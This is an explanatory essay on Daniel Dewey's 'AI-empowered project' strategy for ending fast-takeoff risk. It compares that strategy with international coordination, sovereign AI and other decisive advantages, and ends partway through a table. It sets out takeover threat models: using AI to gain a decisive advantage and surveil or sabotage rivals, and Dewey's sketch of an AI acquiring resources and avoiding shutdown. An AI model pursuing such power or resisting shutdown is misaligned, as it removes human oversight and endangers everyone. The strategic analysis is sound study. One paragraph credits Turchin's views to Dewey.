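# Daniel Dewey's AI-Empowered Project Strategy for Ending Fast-Takeoff Risk

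## The problem Dewey set out to solve

An AI-empowered project is a group of people who use artificial intelligence, without letting it act on its own authority, to become powerful enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. The name comes from Daniel Dewey, who worked in the mid-2010s at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Nick Bostrom's research institute at the University of Oxford. In *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, Dewey (2015) reviewed ways humanity might get out of a period when every advanced AI project could end in catastrophe. The AI-empowered project is one of four kinds of strategy he thought could plausibly work.

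The chapter circulated online before it appeared in print. In June 2015, someone on a public forum linked to a PDF on Dewey's website and asked Nate Soares, the new head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on technical AI safety), whether he accepted its "exponential decay model". Soares replied that he mostly agreed with the paper (Soares 2015, *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*). An FHI notice of 16 December 2015 linked to the same PDF. The printed version is on pages 243 to 266 of *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the philosopher Vincent Müller edited for CRC Press. Most of that book reprints papers from an earlier conference on AI risk, but Dewey wrote his chapter for the new volume.

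### Takeoff, control and kinds of AI

An existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Dewey was concerned with the existential risk from a fast takeoff, a rise in AI capability from roughly human level to far beyond it that is too quick for anyone else to respond. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a fast takeoff as taking minutes, hours or days. The usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which an AI improves its own design and each improved version is better at making further improvements. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, distinguishes a fast takeoff from ordinary exponential growth by its shrinking doubling time. Capabilities might double every month, then every week, then every day, rather than steadily every year.

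A takeoff is dangerous because of what Bostrom called the control problem, the difficulty of making a very capable AI do what its builders intend. Solving it is extra work, because a team can in principle learn to build a powerful system without learning to control it.

Bostrom also sorted advanced AI systems by what they do:

- An oracle answers questions.
- A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one.
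- A sovereign acts in the world on its own authority, in pursuit of broad and perhaps very long-term goals.
- A tool is more like ordinary software, with no goals of its own.

Dewey drew the same distinction between his strategies, treating sovereign AI as a separate class from the AI-empowered project. Limited AI works on questions or tasks that people set for it, and can include oracles, tools and genies with narrowly bounded commands.

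Dewey considers what follows if, at some point in the future, each AI project carries some existential risk from fast takeoff. People disagree about whether a fast takeoff will happen. Soares told his questioners that he "fairly strongly" expected one, and that AI scientists at a recent dinner party, some of them very skeptical about long-term safety worries, had all said the same. This puzzled him because a survey of Bostrom's had found it to be a minority view. In the chapter after Dewey's, Mark Bishop argues that machines will lack consciousness, understanding and insight, so they will never reach superintelligence and the existential worry is misplaced. Müller (2016), in the editorial to *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that either camp could turn out to be wrong and that this was reason enough to look into the consequences.

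### The decay model

Dewey concludes that humanity's chances of survival therefore decay exponentially until the risk period ends. If each project independently has probability p of causing an existential catastrophe, humanity survives one project with probability 1 − p, and n projects with probability (1 − p)^n. Dewey's abstract gives no value for p, so the values below are only illustrations.

| Risk per project (p) | Chance of surviving 100 projects | Project at which survival falls below one half |
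|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 693rd |
| 1% | 37% | 69th |
| 3% | 5% | 23rd |
| 10% | 0.003% | 7th |

Müller argues in his editorial that even a 3 percent chance of extinction would justify research on AI risk, just as a 3 percent chance of a crash would be reason enough to get off a plane. In the problem Dewey addresses, the risk recurs with each AI project, as it does for a passenger who has to keep boarding planes. At 3 percent per flight, that passenger is more likely dead than alive after 23 flights. Cutting the risk per project from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would help a great deal, since humanity could then run about ten times as many projects for the same total risk. But humanity's chance of survival would keep falling, though more slowly. Dewey therefore looked for ways to end the risk period, not only to make each project safer.

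The independence assumption fails if all projects share some unknown feature that makes them safe or unsafe together. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that fast takeoff is impossible, so that every project is harmless, and a 50 percent chance that each project carries a 2 percent risk. The average risk per project is still 1 percent, but the chance of surviving 100 projects is about 57 percent, compared with 37 percent under independence, and it never drops below 50 percent however many projects there are. After 100 projects without disaster, the probability that fast takeoff is impossible rises from 50 to 88 percent. This is reassuring for someone who is unsure whether fast takeoff is possible, but it doesn't weaken Dewey's conditional, which supposes that each project carries some risk.

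Constant risk is the more doubtful assumption. Exponential decay requires only that p stay above some positive floor, but p may keep falling if safety knowledge accumulates and developers share it. Suppose p starts at 1 percent and shrinks by a tenth with every project, to 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on. The risks from an endless series of projects then sum to only 10 percent, and humanity's chance of surviving them all is about 90 percent. In that case nobody would need a strategy for ending the risk period, because the risk would fade by itself.

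Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, holds a similar view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread because job candidates and customers reward them.

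Amodei granted in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives can also spur a race to the bottom that makes the risks worse. In 2015, Soares named international coordination as the most neglected part of the problem, because it is much harder to ensure that someone builds a well-aligned AI during an arms race. If haste doubles the risk per project from 1 to 2 percent, the chance of survival falls below one half at the 35th project instead of the 69th. A race probably also means more projects per year, so humanity would reach that point in fewer years.

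The decay model is more than a metaphor, though it isn't a law. Amodei is surely right that p is not fixed, but this answers Dewey's concern only if p falls fast enough for all developers, including the least careful.

### From incremental work to complete strategies

Dewey did not always think it useful to look for a way to end the risk altogether. In his May 2014 slides, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey, 2014), he described how a catastrophe might happen by accident. Someone unintentionally misuses a system that is extremely powerful at inference and planning. The system then pursues subgoals that are useful for almost any goal, such as acquiring resources, improving itself and avoiding shutdown, with global side effects as it spreads its own infrastructure and neutralizes threats. Any one use might go well, but over many uses, he wrote, such an accident "becomes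 likely". This is already the decay argument, applied to uses of AI instead of projects.

He then listed possible solutions: safety engineering, regulation of some kinds of AI, and two "radical" options (extreme regulation backed by surveillance, and a controlled intelligence explosion with humane values). He thought planning and enacting a complete solution was "probably too hard" because too little information was available. He preferred incremental work to make future people better informed about the risks, better coordinated, and more knowledgeable about technical safety. His model was climate science, where part-time academic work in the field's early days turned out to matter a lot. He warned that the process might take tens to hundreds of years.

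Dewey seems to have changed his mind by the time of the chapter a year later, though perhaps only modestly. He now reviewed complete strategies, but he sorted them into classes and claimed only that they could plausibly work, which is far short of having a plan. He also continued the incremental research. *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem* (Dewey, October 2015) divided the field into technical foresight, strategy and system design, all of which were at an early stage. The two radical options of 2014 seem to be early versions of two classes in the chapter, international coordination and sovereign AI, but neither option resembles the AI-empowered project.

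### What a strategy has to cope with

Dewey drew up three requirements for an effective strategy.

The strategy must be resilient to government involvement, by which Dewey meant nationalized projects, regulation and restriction. A plan that relies on a small private team doing the right thing is worth little if the state takes over the team or forbids its work as soon as officials grasp the stakes. Such intervention has become less hypothetical. Amodei's November 2026 proposals would let the government block the training of frontier models, even ones a company intends to use only internally.

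A strategy for ending fast-takeoff risk must also account for the added difficulty of solving some form of the control problem. If two teams are equally good at building AI, and one spends two more years learning how to control it, the other will finish first. A strategy that needs a controlled AI must therefore make up those two years through a head start, a slowdown, or some way of getting by with an easier version of the problem.

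It must also deal with the many projects that will be unable or unwilling to make that investment. In the decay model, these projects may account for most of the danger. Imagine 90 careful projects with a risk of 0.1 percent each and 10 careless ones with a risk of 5 percent each. The chance of surviving all 100 is about 55 percent. If the careful projects make their own systems perfectly safe, the chance rises only to 60 percent, and raising it further requires changing what the careless projects do.

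Anthropic provided an example in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*: the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights before continuing. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that he could also extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

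The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate how much time was gained when Anthropic stopped one training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that dangerous capabilities arrive a median of 2 to 3 days later, a figure the group thinks is slightly too low. Rivals are part of the reason the gain is so small, but Anthropic's decision to continue its research explains much of it. Amodei has proposed a stronger measure, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model for its own AI research, but this would also gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found with the same group's model that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would continue with the previous model, which is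 only slightly behind. Amodei has argued for gaining an extra year or two. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, used made-up numbers to explain why a company might not stop on its own. If things have an 80 percent chance of going right when your company moves fast and a 60 percent chance when anyone else does, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. But every company that believes itself the most careful can reason this way, and they cannot all be right. After an earlier round of temporary slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. This amounts to the requirement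 about unwilling projects that Dewey set out eleven years earlier.

Dewey identified two resources for dealing with these difficulties. One is powerful AI itself, which a project could use to end the risk period. The other is governments, which have an incentive to reduce the risk from fast takeoff and can do things no private group can, such as make and enforce laws. Governments are also among the difficulties, since a government that can restrain reckless projects can also seize or obstruct a careful one. These considerations led him to four classes of strategy: international coordination, sovereign AI, the AI-empowered project, and some other decisive technological advantage.

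He was not alone in declining to commit to a single option. When the questioner pressed Soares for a favorite in June 2015, someone else in the thread offered an interpretation of the "median FHI view". It was to keep all four options open, along with any that nobody had thought of yet, because every one of them looked "really hard to achieve".

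## How a project would use limited AI to end the risk period

An AI-empowered project starts with a powerful AI and ends with nobody able to set off an uncontrolled takeoff. The four-step division below is reconstructed from Dewey's requirements and later writing on similar plans.

### Four steps

The project must first build a powerful but controllable AI that answers hard questions or carries out bounded tasks on request. This takes computing power, skilled people and extra time for work on control. The worst failure is that the AI isn't under control and the project causes the catastrophe it set out to prevent. The AI could also be safe but too weak to matter, or a less careful rival could finish first. This step comes from Dewey, who asked for a solution to only "some form" of the control problem. A project that limits its AI to short, checkable tasks might need to solve only an easier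 form of the problem than a project building a sovereign AI.

The AI's output can't stop anyone by itself, so people then have to turn it into a decisive advantage, perhaps a new weapon, a better way of gathering intelligence, or a huge economic lead. Dewey listed "other decisive technological advantage" as a separate class, which implies that he expected an AI-empowered project to gain one too. The account here of how it would do so is a reconstruction. Building and testing the technology takes time, during which secrets leak and rivals catch up. The project may also misjudge how far ahead it is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a possible phase change after which the leader can hold its advantage indefinitely. An AI-empowered project might need only a smaller or shorter-lived advantage, since it has to stop only one activity, and only while the danger lasts.

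Once it has its advantage, the project has to find and stop every unsafe project. Dewey's worry about developers who are unable or unwilling to invest in control makes this step necessary, but the methods described here are again a reconstruction. The project would need to know who has enough computing power to be dangerous and what they are doing with it. It would also need some way to make them stop, such as law, payment, sabotage or force. If enforcement missed even a few projects, it would slow the accumulation of risk without ending the risk period. Suppose each project carries a 1 percent risk and enforcement stops 95 of every 100. Humanity would then have a 95 percent chance of surviving each batch of 100, compared with 37 percent without enforcement, but its chance of surviving 20 batches would be only 37 percent.

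The project would have to keep watch until the danger has passed or it can hand the job to someone else. This step draws the least on Dewey, although his goal of ending the risk period implies something like it. The watch could end once researchers understand how to control AI so well that even careless developers build safe systems, or the project could pass its authority to an institution that other countries accept. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagined a project that could take over the world but never does, and uses its AI to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects. Failures at this stage would be gradual, because computing gets cheaper, know-how spreads, the people in charge change, and temporary power with no agreed end date tends to become permanent.

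### Strong enough to stop everyone, limited enough to control

An AI would have to be very capable to stop every other developer on Earth, and more capable AIs are harder to control. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build superintelligence, argues that the case for racing assumes the technology could overpower a superpower's military. If so, a state that builds it and loses control of it faces an existential threat.

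In June 2015, Soares answered questions and described the AI that such a project would need. He thought it would be hard to build a system that is better than people at designing AI, and has access to its own software and new hardware, without it rapidly improving itself. A hardware bottleneck might prevent this, or every operator of every AI might remove all incentives for self-improvement, but he thought both were unlikely. He found it more plausible that the first AI could be strong enough to prevent all intelligence explosions (runaway self-improvement) but built not to improve itself, if the frontrunners explicitly tried for this. He still considered it "a difficult target to hit".

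The right level of capability is difficult to hit. A system that is slightly too weak leaves other projects free to go ahead, but one strong enough to stop them is also strong enough for a design mistake to be disastrous. Its builders may not be able to tell in advance which kind they have. Soares could nonetheless name only two paths to victory, which were an aligned AI at least powerful enough to prevent intelligence explosions safely and very large amounts of global coordination. He thought the AI path looked slightly more promising.

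Defenders of the strategy can reply that a more powerful AI need not be more dangerous. An AI might be far better than any person at finding flaws in software or searching intelligence files, and hopeless at everything else, while people decide what to do with the results. This reply is good for technical work with a clear end but weaker for policing. Watching the whole world for years is a broad, long-term task, and a sovereign AI is distinguished by its pursuit of broad, long-term goals. To avoid building one, the project must divide the job into smaller tasks and have people make the decisions between them. This slows the project down, and the people it is trying to catch may be using AI without that restraint.

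### A nanny made of narrow AI

Alexey Turchin's 2018 manuscript *Narrow AI Nanny* contains the most detailed plan of this kind. Turchin assumes that nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe, and looks for a temporary way to prevent one. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had earlier proposed an "AI Nanny" that would watch over the world and delay superintelligence. Turchin objects that Goertzel's nanny would itself be superintelligent, so its builders would face the same control problem.

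He describes a dilemma in which artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the broad problem-solving ability of a person) must both exist and not exist. Nobody should build it, because nobody can prove it safe. But without powerful AI, nobody can stop others from building it or protect the world from other dangers such as engineered pandemics. He proposes using a narrow AI instead, which would draw its strength from enormous amounts of data and other resources and need little intelligence of its own.

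Turchin lists several reasons why an AI that doesn't improve itself might be enough. It might be better at the skills that win conflicts than at programming AI. It would then need only enough offensive ability to beat humanity's defenses, a condition he takes from the researcher Kaj Sotala. Such an AI should also be easier to align, because people can monitor its goals and it is less likely to interpret them in unexpected ways. He concedes that most of what he describes would give only what Sotala calls a "major" advantage, well short of a decisive one. The smaller the advantage, the riskier and more violent its use is likely to be.

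He expects the builder to be the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the US National Security Agency (NSA) or the Chinese government. An agency like the NSA has almost unlimited money, vast stores of data and a great many mathematicians. It can absorb everyone else's published research without sharing its own. It can also combine an AI with assets that no company has, including nuclear weapons, so the same AI would be far more useful to it than to a company. He lists code-breaking, cyberweapons, drone swarms and better nuclear strategy among the possible advantages.

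Turchin's plan also has four steps: the project gains a decisive advantage and knows that it has one, uses it to take over the world, sets up global surveillance, and then either bans advanced AI research or lets it proceed slowly along a safe path. Knowing that it is ahead is hard because rivals bluff. In 1947, two years before its first atomic test, the Soviet Union hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret. Turchin therefore thinks the project should seek dominance in information first. His model is the Allies' breaking of the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. He argues that the code-breakers could tell they were ahead because the Germans did not switch to harder codes.

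What he calls the AI Police would carry out the surveillance. They would install monitoring instruments in every research center capable of dangerous AI work, identify the people involved, and search data for early signs of illegal projects. One precedent he gives is New Orleans, where police used Palantir software to identify potential criminals by their social connections. Intelligence agencies already do all of this, he writes, and the main difference is that the AI Police would have no blind spots. He worries, however, about a blind spot at the center of the system, where nobody would monitor the police themselves, and wonders whether ubiquitous transparency could replace a central authority. A winner whose advantage was in gathering information could easily turn it into such a police force, while one whose advantage was in nuclear strategy would have to invent the policing in a hurry.

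Turchin calls this solution "dangerous but realistic" and does not recommend it. It means "starting a war against the whole world" with a limited lead, and a government that overestimated its lead could cause a world war. The government's motives would more likely be nationalist than humanitarian, though he thinks the winner would suppress other AI projects anyway. If the new rulers later built more advanced AI to deal with new dangers, they would face the control problem again. He would much prefer a UN committee for the prevention of global risks, but he thinks even the committee would need AI Police.

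Dewey is clearly right that the plan is dangerous, but it may not be realistic. In 2018 he could write that narrow AI was advancing while AGI lagged, but the most capable systems are now general-purpose models. An agency that wanted his code-breaker today would probably start from one of those and take on some of the control problem he hoped to avoid. He also expects any decisive advantage to last no more than a year, which leaves very little time to take over the world and put it under surveillance.

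### Does a decisive advantage need a fast takeoff?

A fast takeoff would make it easier for one project to pull far ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In that time, AI systems could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman.

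Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a slower takeoff could have the same result. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects sharing in the progress. Even then, he saw an over 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo argued from military history. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He suggested that if countries had similar ratings for war, then at several points in the last 300 years the strongest country would have been rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. A single warship of a new type could defeat whole fleets of the previous type. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead when it is 100 times faster. He thought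 a well-funded project could keep its secrets that long. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb.

Kokotajlo later found the flaw himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project has 12 discoveries its rivals lack, and the rivals make 12 a year. The project is one year ahead. If everyone's progress speeds up tenfold, the rivals need only about five weeks to make those 12 discoveries, and the project needs a lead of 120 to stay a year ahead.

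Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's acceleration instead comes from a wind that blows on both cars, just as public research helps every project, the leader gains a little distance but its lead in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concluded that staying 3 years ahead throughout a slow takeoff would be nearly as hard for a project as stretching a lead from 3 years to 30 would have been for a leader in the 20th century.

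He stood by the claim that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if a project could keep it, and he thought a company might keep it by doing perhaps 30 percent of the important research itself. But in the comments under the *Review* he wrote that the corrected argument leads to "something close to the opposite conclusion". A decisive advantage without a fast takeoff remains possible, but it is less likely than he first thought, and more likely for a large state than for a company. Paul Christiano, whose view of a slow takeoff he had borrowed, accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a smaller body could.

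By 2026 Kokotajlo was working on a different solution. He and others wrote *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap in which the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other to delay superintelligence. He discussed it on a Lawfare podcast.

### How far ahead the leaders are

By Amodei's figures, the usual lead is no more than a few months among American companies and 6 to 12 months over Chinese models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so the lead over those is probably similar or slightly longer. By Kokotajlo's rule, a 6-month lead is equivalent to 30 years of the Industrial Revolution only if progress is 60 times faster than it was then. A 3-month lead would require progress 120 times faster, which is outside the range he considered. Amodei's figures also describe leads before any great acceleration, which would tend to shorten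 them.

Rivals can also copy a project's model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information to detect Chinese competitors who extract results from their models, a practice known as adversarial distillation. A project could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but it would then have to pay for its computers without revenue from that model.

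Companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so the gap between them might be larger than comparisons of public models show. But a recent episode in cryptography suggests that several companies' best private models are also close in ability.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. A day later, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, described months of private talks between the labs and the government.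 According to the article, which interstice (2026) reposted on LessWrong, Google had also told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on this kind of mathematics, though to a lesser extent. If two or three companies reach similar results around the same time, none has much of a lead.

Turchin listed code-breaking as one route to a decisive advantage and the NSA as one of the likeliest builders, but private companies made the discoveries. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times story that the agency asked both companies to halt the work and leave any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with it. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied this by December 4. The article that interstice reposted also describes a request to pause. It says it is unclear whether every lab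 complied and reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. Anthropic had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in some detail, neither of which affected any system in use.

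An AI-empowered project should therefore expect its government to get involved as soon as its AI produces something important, and perhaps well before the public hears of it. Anthropic and OpenAI were not trying to gain power over anyone, so their experience is weak evidence about a project that is. But officials seem unlikely to be more relaxed about such a project.

The episode also suggests that such an advantage can be short-lived. The NSA has publicly urged a switch to post-quantum standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. Other countries can switch too, which would make weaknesses in the old methods much less useful. The Allies, by contrast, could go on reading Enigma messages because they kept their success secret.

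### When an attempt would be worth the risk

Whether a project should try any of this depends on what would happen otherwise. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Dewey or the other writers above. Let S be humanity's chance of surviving the risk period if nobody makes the attempt. Let q be the chance that the attempt causes a catastrophe, and let s be the chance that it ends the risk period if it causes no catastrophe. Suppose that an attempt that fails without causing a catastrophe leaves S unchanged. The chance of survival with the attempt is then (1 − q)(s + (1 − s)S), and the attempt helps if this is greater than S. The table gives the highest q at which the attempt does not lower the chance of survival.

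| Chance of ending the risk period (s) | Break-even q if S = 37% | Break-even q if S = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 2% |
| 50% | 46% | 11% |
| 90% | 61% | 18% |

If 100 projects each carry a 1 percent risk of destroying everyone, humanity's chance of surviving them all, S, is about 37 percent. An attempt to end the risk period with even odds of success would then be worth making, despite a 40 percent chance of destroying everyone. If S were 80 percent, the same attempt would be reckless. Even a project nearly certain to succeed if it avoided catastrophe would be worth attempting only if its risk of catastrophe were no more than about 20 percent.

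The assumption that failure leaves S unchanged is optimistic. A failed bid for a decisive advantage could speed up the race or leave dangerous technology in more hands, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a state seeking a monopoly on power can expect its rivals to retaliate. If failure lowered S from 80 to 60 percent, then with s at 50 percent the attempt could at best break even, and only if q were zero. The project would also have to estimate these numbers itself. If several groups make their own estimates, the first to act will probably be one that underestimates S or q.

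## How the strategy compares with Dewey's other three

Whether an AI-empowered project is worth its risks depends on S, humanity's chance of survival if nobody attempts one. That chance comes partly from luck and partly from the other three strategies that Dewey thought could plausibly end the risk period. A group that gives up on those strategies too easily will underestimate S and act too soon.

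### International coordination

Governments could end the risk period by agreeing not to build dangerous AI and enforcing the ban on everyone, including each other. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, sketch a United Nations agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would demand openness and carry out inspections, and a coalition would use sanctions or force against countries that refused. They think it would need much tighter and swifter control than the nuclear agency has, which would make it "functionally equivalent to a world government". They think such a body could win support only after a spectacular accident, such as a computer virus hacking hundreds of airplanes and crashing them into nuclear power plants.

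The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent for international control of AI. The United States proposed the plan in 1946 to put nuclear research under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Turchin and colleagues cite Dewey's chapter for the comparison with AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, divides the job into two stages. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery to shut down dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. They could later use it for a "Halt", a global moratorium that might last decades. Countries that disagree about the danger could still agree to build the Off Switch, because building it wouldn't commit them to using it.

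A Halt would have to survive many changes of government. Barnett and Scher want it to be sturdier than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. An agreement with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years. If the yearly chance of collapse is 5 percent, the chance of lasting that long falls to 21 percent. But a collapse would only restart the risk period, which is much better than a catastrophe.

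A ban can begin without anyone controlling a powerful AI, but it can't safely end until someone solves the control problem. This is why Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a ban, even though it is the option they favor. They also worry that central control of the world's computing power could make authoritarian rule easier.

### Sovereign AI

A sovereign AI would end the risk period by acting on its own authority against dangerous AI. According to Turchin and colleagues, Dewey distinguished between two ways of doing this. A proactive AI prevents anyone from creating other AIs, if necessary by preemptive war, while a reactive AI only limits other fast takeoffs or makes them safe. Dewey thought that people could gain either kind of advantage with an AI that doesn't improve itself, so an AI-empowered project could also be proactive or reactive. A reactive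 project would have to work very quickly, because if a takeoff can happen in hours, people who need a week to decide what to do would act too late.

The builders of a sovereign AI need nobody else's consent, but they have to get its goals right. Soares used diamonds to explain how hard this is. Suppose you reward an AI for every carbon atom bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI later learns nuclear physics, and its new picture of the world contains protons and neutrons but nothing labeled "carbon". You want it to work out that you meant six-proton nuclei, but it could instead decide that none of them is true carbon and search the universe for some. In 2015 Soares did not know how to write a program that would reliably make diamonds, even with unlimited computing power, and human values are much harder to define than diamonds.

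He hoped that researchers could build an AI that figures out how to act as intended, instead of writing its values in by hand. Even so, he thought civilization had "better be really dang mature" before it gave control to such a system.

Rob Bensinger, who was helping Soares answer questions, pointed out a trade-off between AIs that resist their users and AIs that accept correction. Resistance is safer when the AI is right and the user is wrong, for example because the user is a would-be dictator, but accepting correction is safer when the AI is wrong. A sovereign AI is at or near the resistant extreme, while an AI-empowered project needs an AI close to the correctable one, which makes the character of the project's users much more important.

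### Some other decisive technological advantage

A country or group might also use a technology other than AI to gain the power to stop dangerous AI. Turchin and colleagues mention powerful nanotechnological weapons. The main attraction of this strategy is that the owner of such weapons could impose a ban on AI without ever having controlled an advanced AI.

The difficulty is that the other technology has to arrive before AI. Soares discussed one possible candidate, whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. He thought it highly likely that researchers working on emulation would learn enough to build brain-like AI before they could emulate a whole brain, in which case their work would bring AI closer.

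This strategy is also becoming harder to distinguish from the AI-empowered project. If AI does much of the work of inventing a weapon, the group that invents it is running an AI-empowered project.

### The four strategies side by side

The entries below are inferences from the arguments above, not Dewey's own ratings.

| Strategy | Who must agree | How much of the control problem must be solved | Who holds power afterwards | Can mistakes be corrected? |
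|---|---|---|---|---|
| International coordination | All major powers | None to begin, all of it before the ban ends | Governments, jointly | Usually, by amending the agreement |
| Sovereign AI | Its builders | Nearly all, including the AI's goals | The AI | Only if the AI allows it |
| AI-empowered project | Its members, and probably their government | Enough for bounded tasks | The project or its government | Yes at first, less so once it is dominant |
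| Other decisive advantage | Whoever has the technology | None to begin, all of it before the ban ends | Whoever has the technology | Only if the owner is willing |

The AI-empowered project avoids the hardest requirement of each strategy in the first two rows. It doesn't have to specify goals for an autonomous AI, and no single hostile government can veto it.

The drawback of an AI-empowered project is that everyone else has to trust a small group of people. The group's values matter in the same way a sovereign AI's goals would, and nobody can inspect either in advance. People can change their minds, and they die, so their errors might be less permanent than a machine's. But a group with a decisive advantage and an obedient AI would be very hard to remove.

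A project can make some promises about this beforehand. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on a hypothetical US government project, recommends that its leaders continuously assess whether they are on track to solve the control problem and stay able to turn away from rapid development if the evidence suggests they are not. This is good advice, but it is easiest to follow early. Barnett and Scher note that changing course may require the people in power to give up that power.

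The other drawback is resistance from states. Turchin and colleagues warn that if an AI built in the United States stopped the creation of another in China, this could count as an act of war under international law. A country that saw a rival deliberately creating such an AI might launch a preemptive nuclear strike to stop it, and even the intention to build one could draw the attention of secret services. They are writing about a superintelligent AI, but a rival government would probably be just as alarmed by people who planned to do the same thing with a weaker one.

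### What Dewey and Soares preferred

Dewey did not think his comparison showed which strategy was best. In June 2015, a forum user named Alex Lundborg asked Soares about the chapter. Soares said he "mostly" agreed with it. Lundborg then asked which strategy he or MIRI preferred, and added that MIRI and FHI both seemed to have an aligned sovereign AI as their end goal.

Dewey wrote the reply quoted earlier, which favored keeping all the options open. He gave this as both his interpretation of the median FHI view and his own view, and summed it up as "no strongly favored strategy". He also thought that most current work in the field, including MIRI's, promoted the first three strategies "pretty well". That would have made the choice between them less urgent, because the same research helped with all three.

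In a follow-up, Dewey linked to another comment, which he took to mean that Soares weakly favored sovereign AI, an AI-empowered project or both over international coordination. He was probably referring to the answer in which Soares called aligned AI slightly more promising than global coordination. If so, Dewey's reading is fair, but the answer doesn't help to choose between the two AI strategies because Soares did not say whether the AI or its builders would be in charge. In the same answer, Soares strongly supported any attempt to make coordination more feasible.

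### Later classifications

Turchin and colleagues divide safety proposals into local solutions, which make one AI safe, and global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. All four of Dewey's strategies are attempts at a global solution. The paper sorts global solutions into four groups:

- Nobody builds advanced AI.
- The first superintelligent AI prevents the creation of others.
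- Many AIs keep each other in check.
- Humans merge with AI or become part of it.

International coordination belongs in the first group. Sovereign AI and the AI-empowered project both fall in or near the second, which obscures their main difference, whether people stay in charge. Dewey's list has no equivalent of the last two groups. He might have doubted that a balance among many AIs would hold during a fast takeoff, when one could pull far ahead of the rest.

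The paper also returns to the AI Nanny. Turchin and colleagues still think a superintelligent nanny would pose the full control problem, but they describe weaker versions, down to a surveillance network with very little intelligence. They hope for a "Goldilocks' path" between a nanny that is too weak and one that is too strong. The AI-empowered project also depends on such a path existing.

Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios, which differ in what governments do, and rate each for four dangers. The second column below, which matches the scenarios to Dewey's strategies, is this report's addition.

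| Scenario | Closest strategy in Dewey's list | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | International coordination | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
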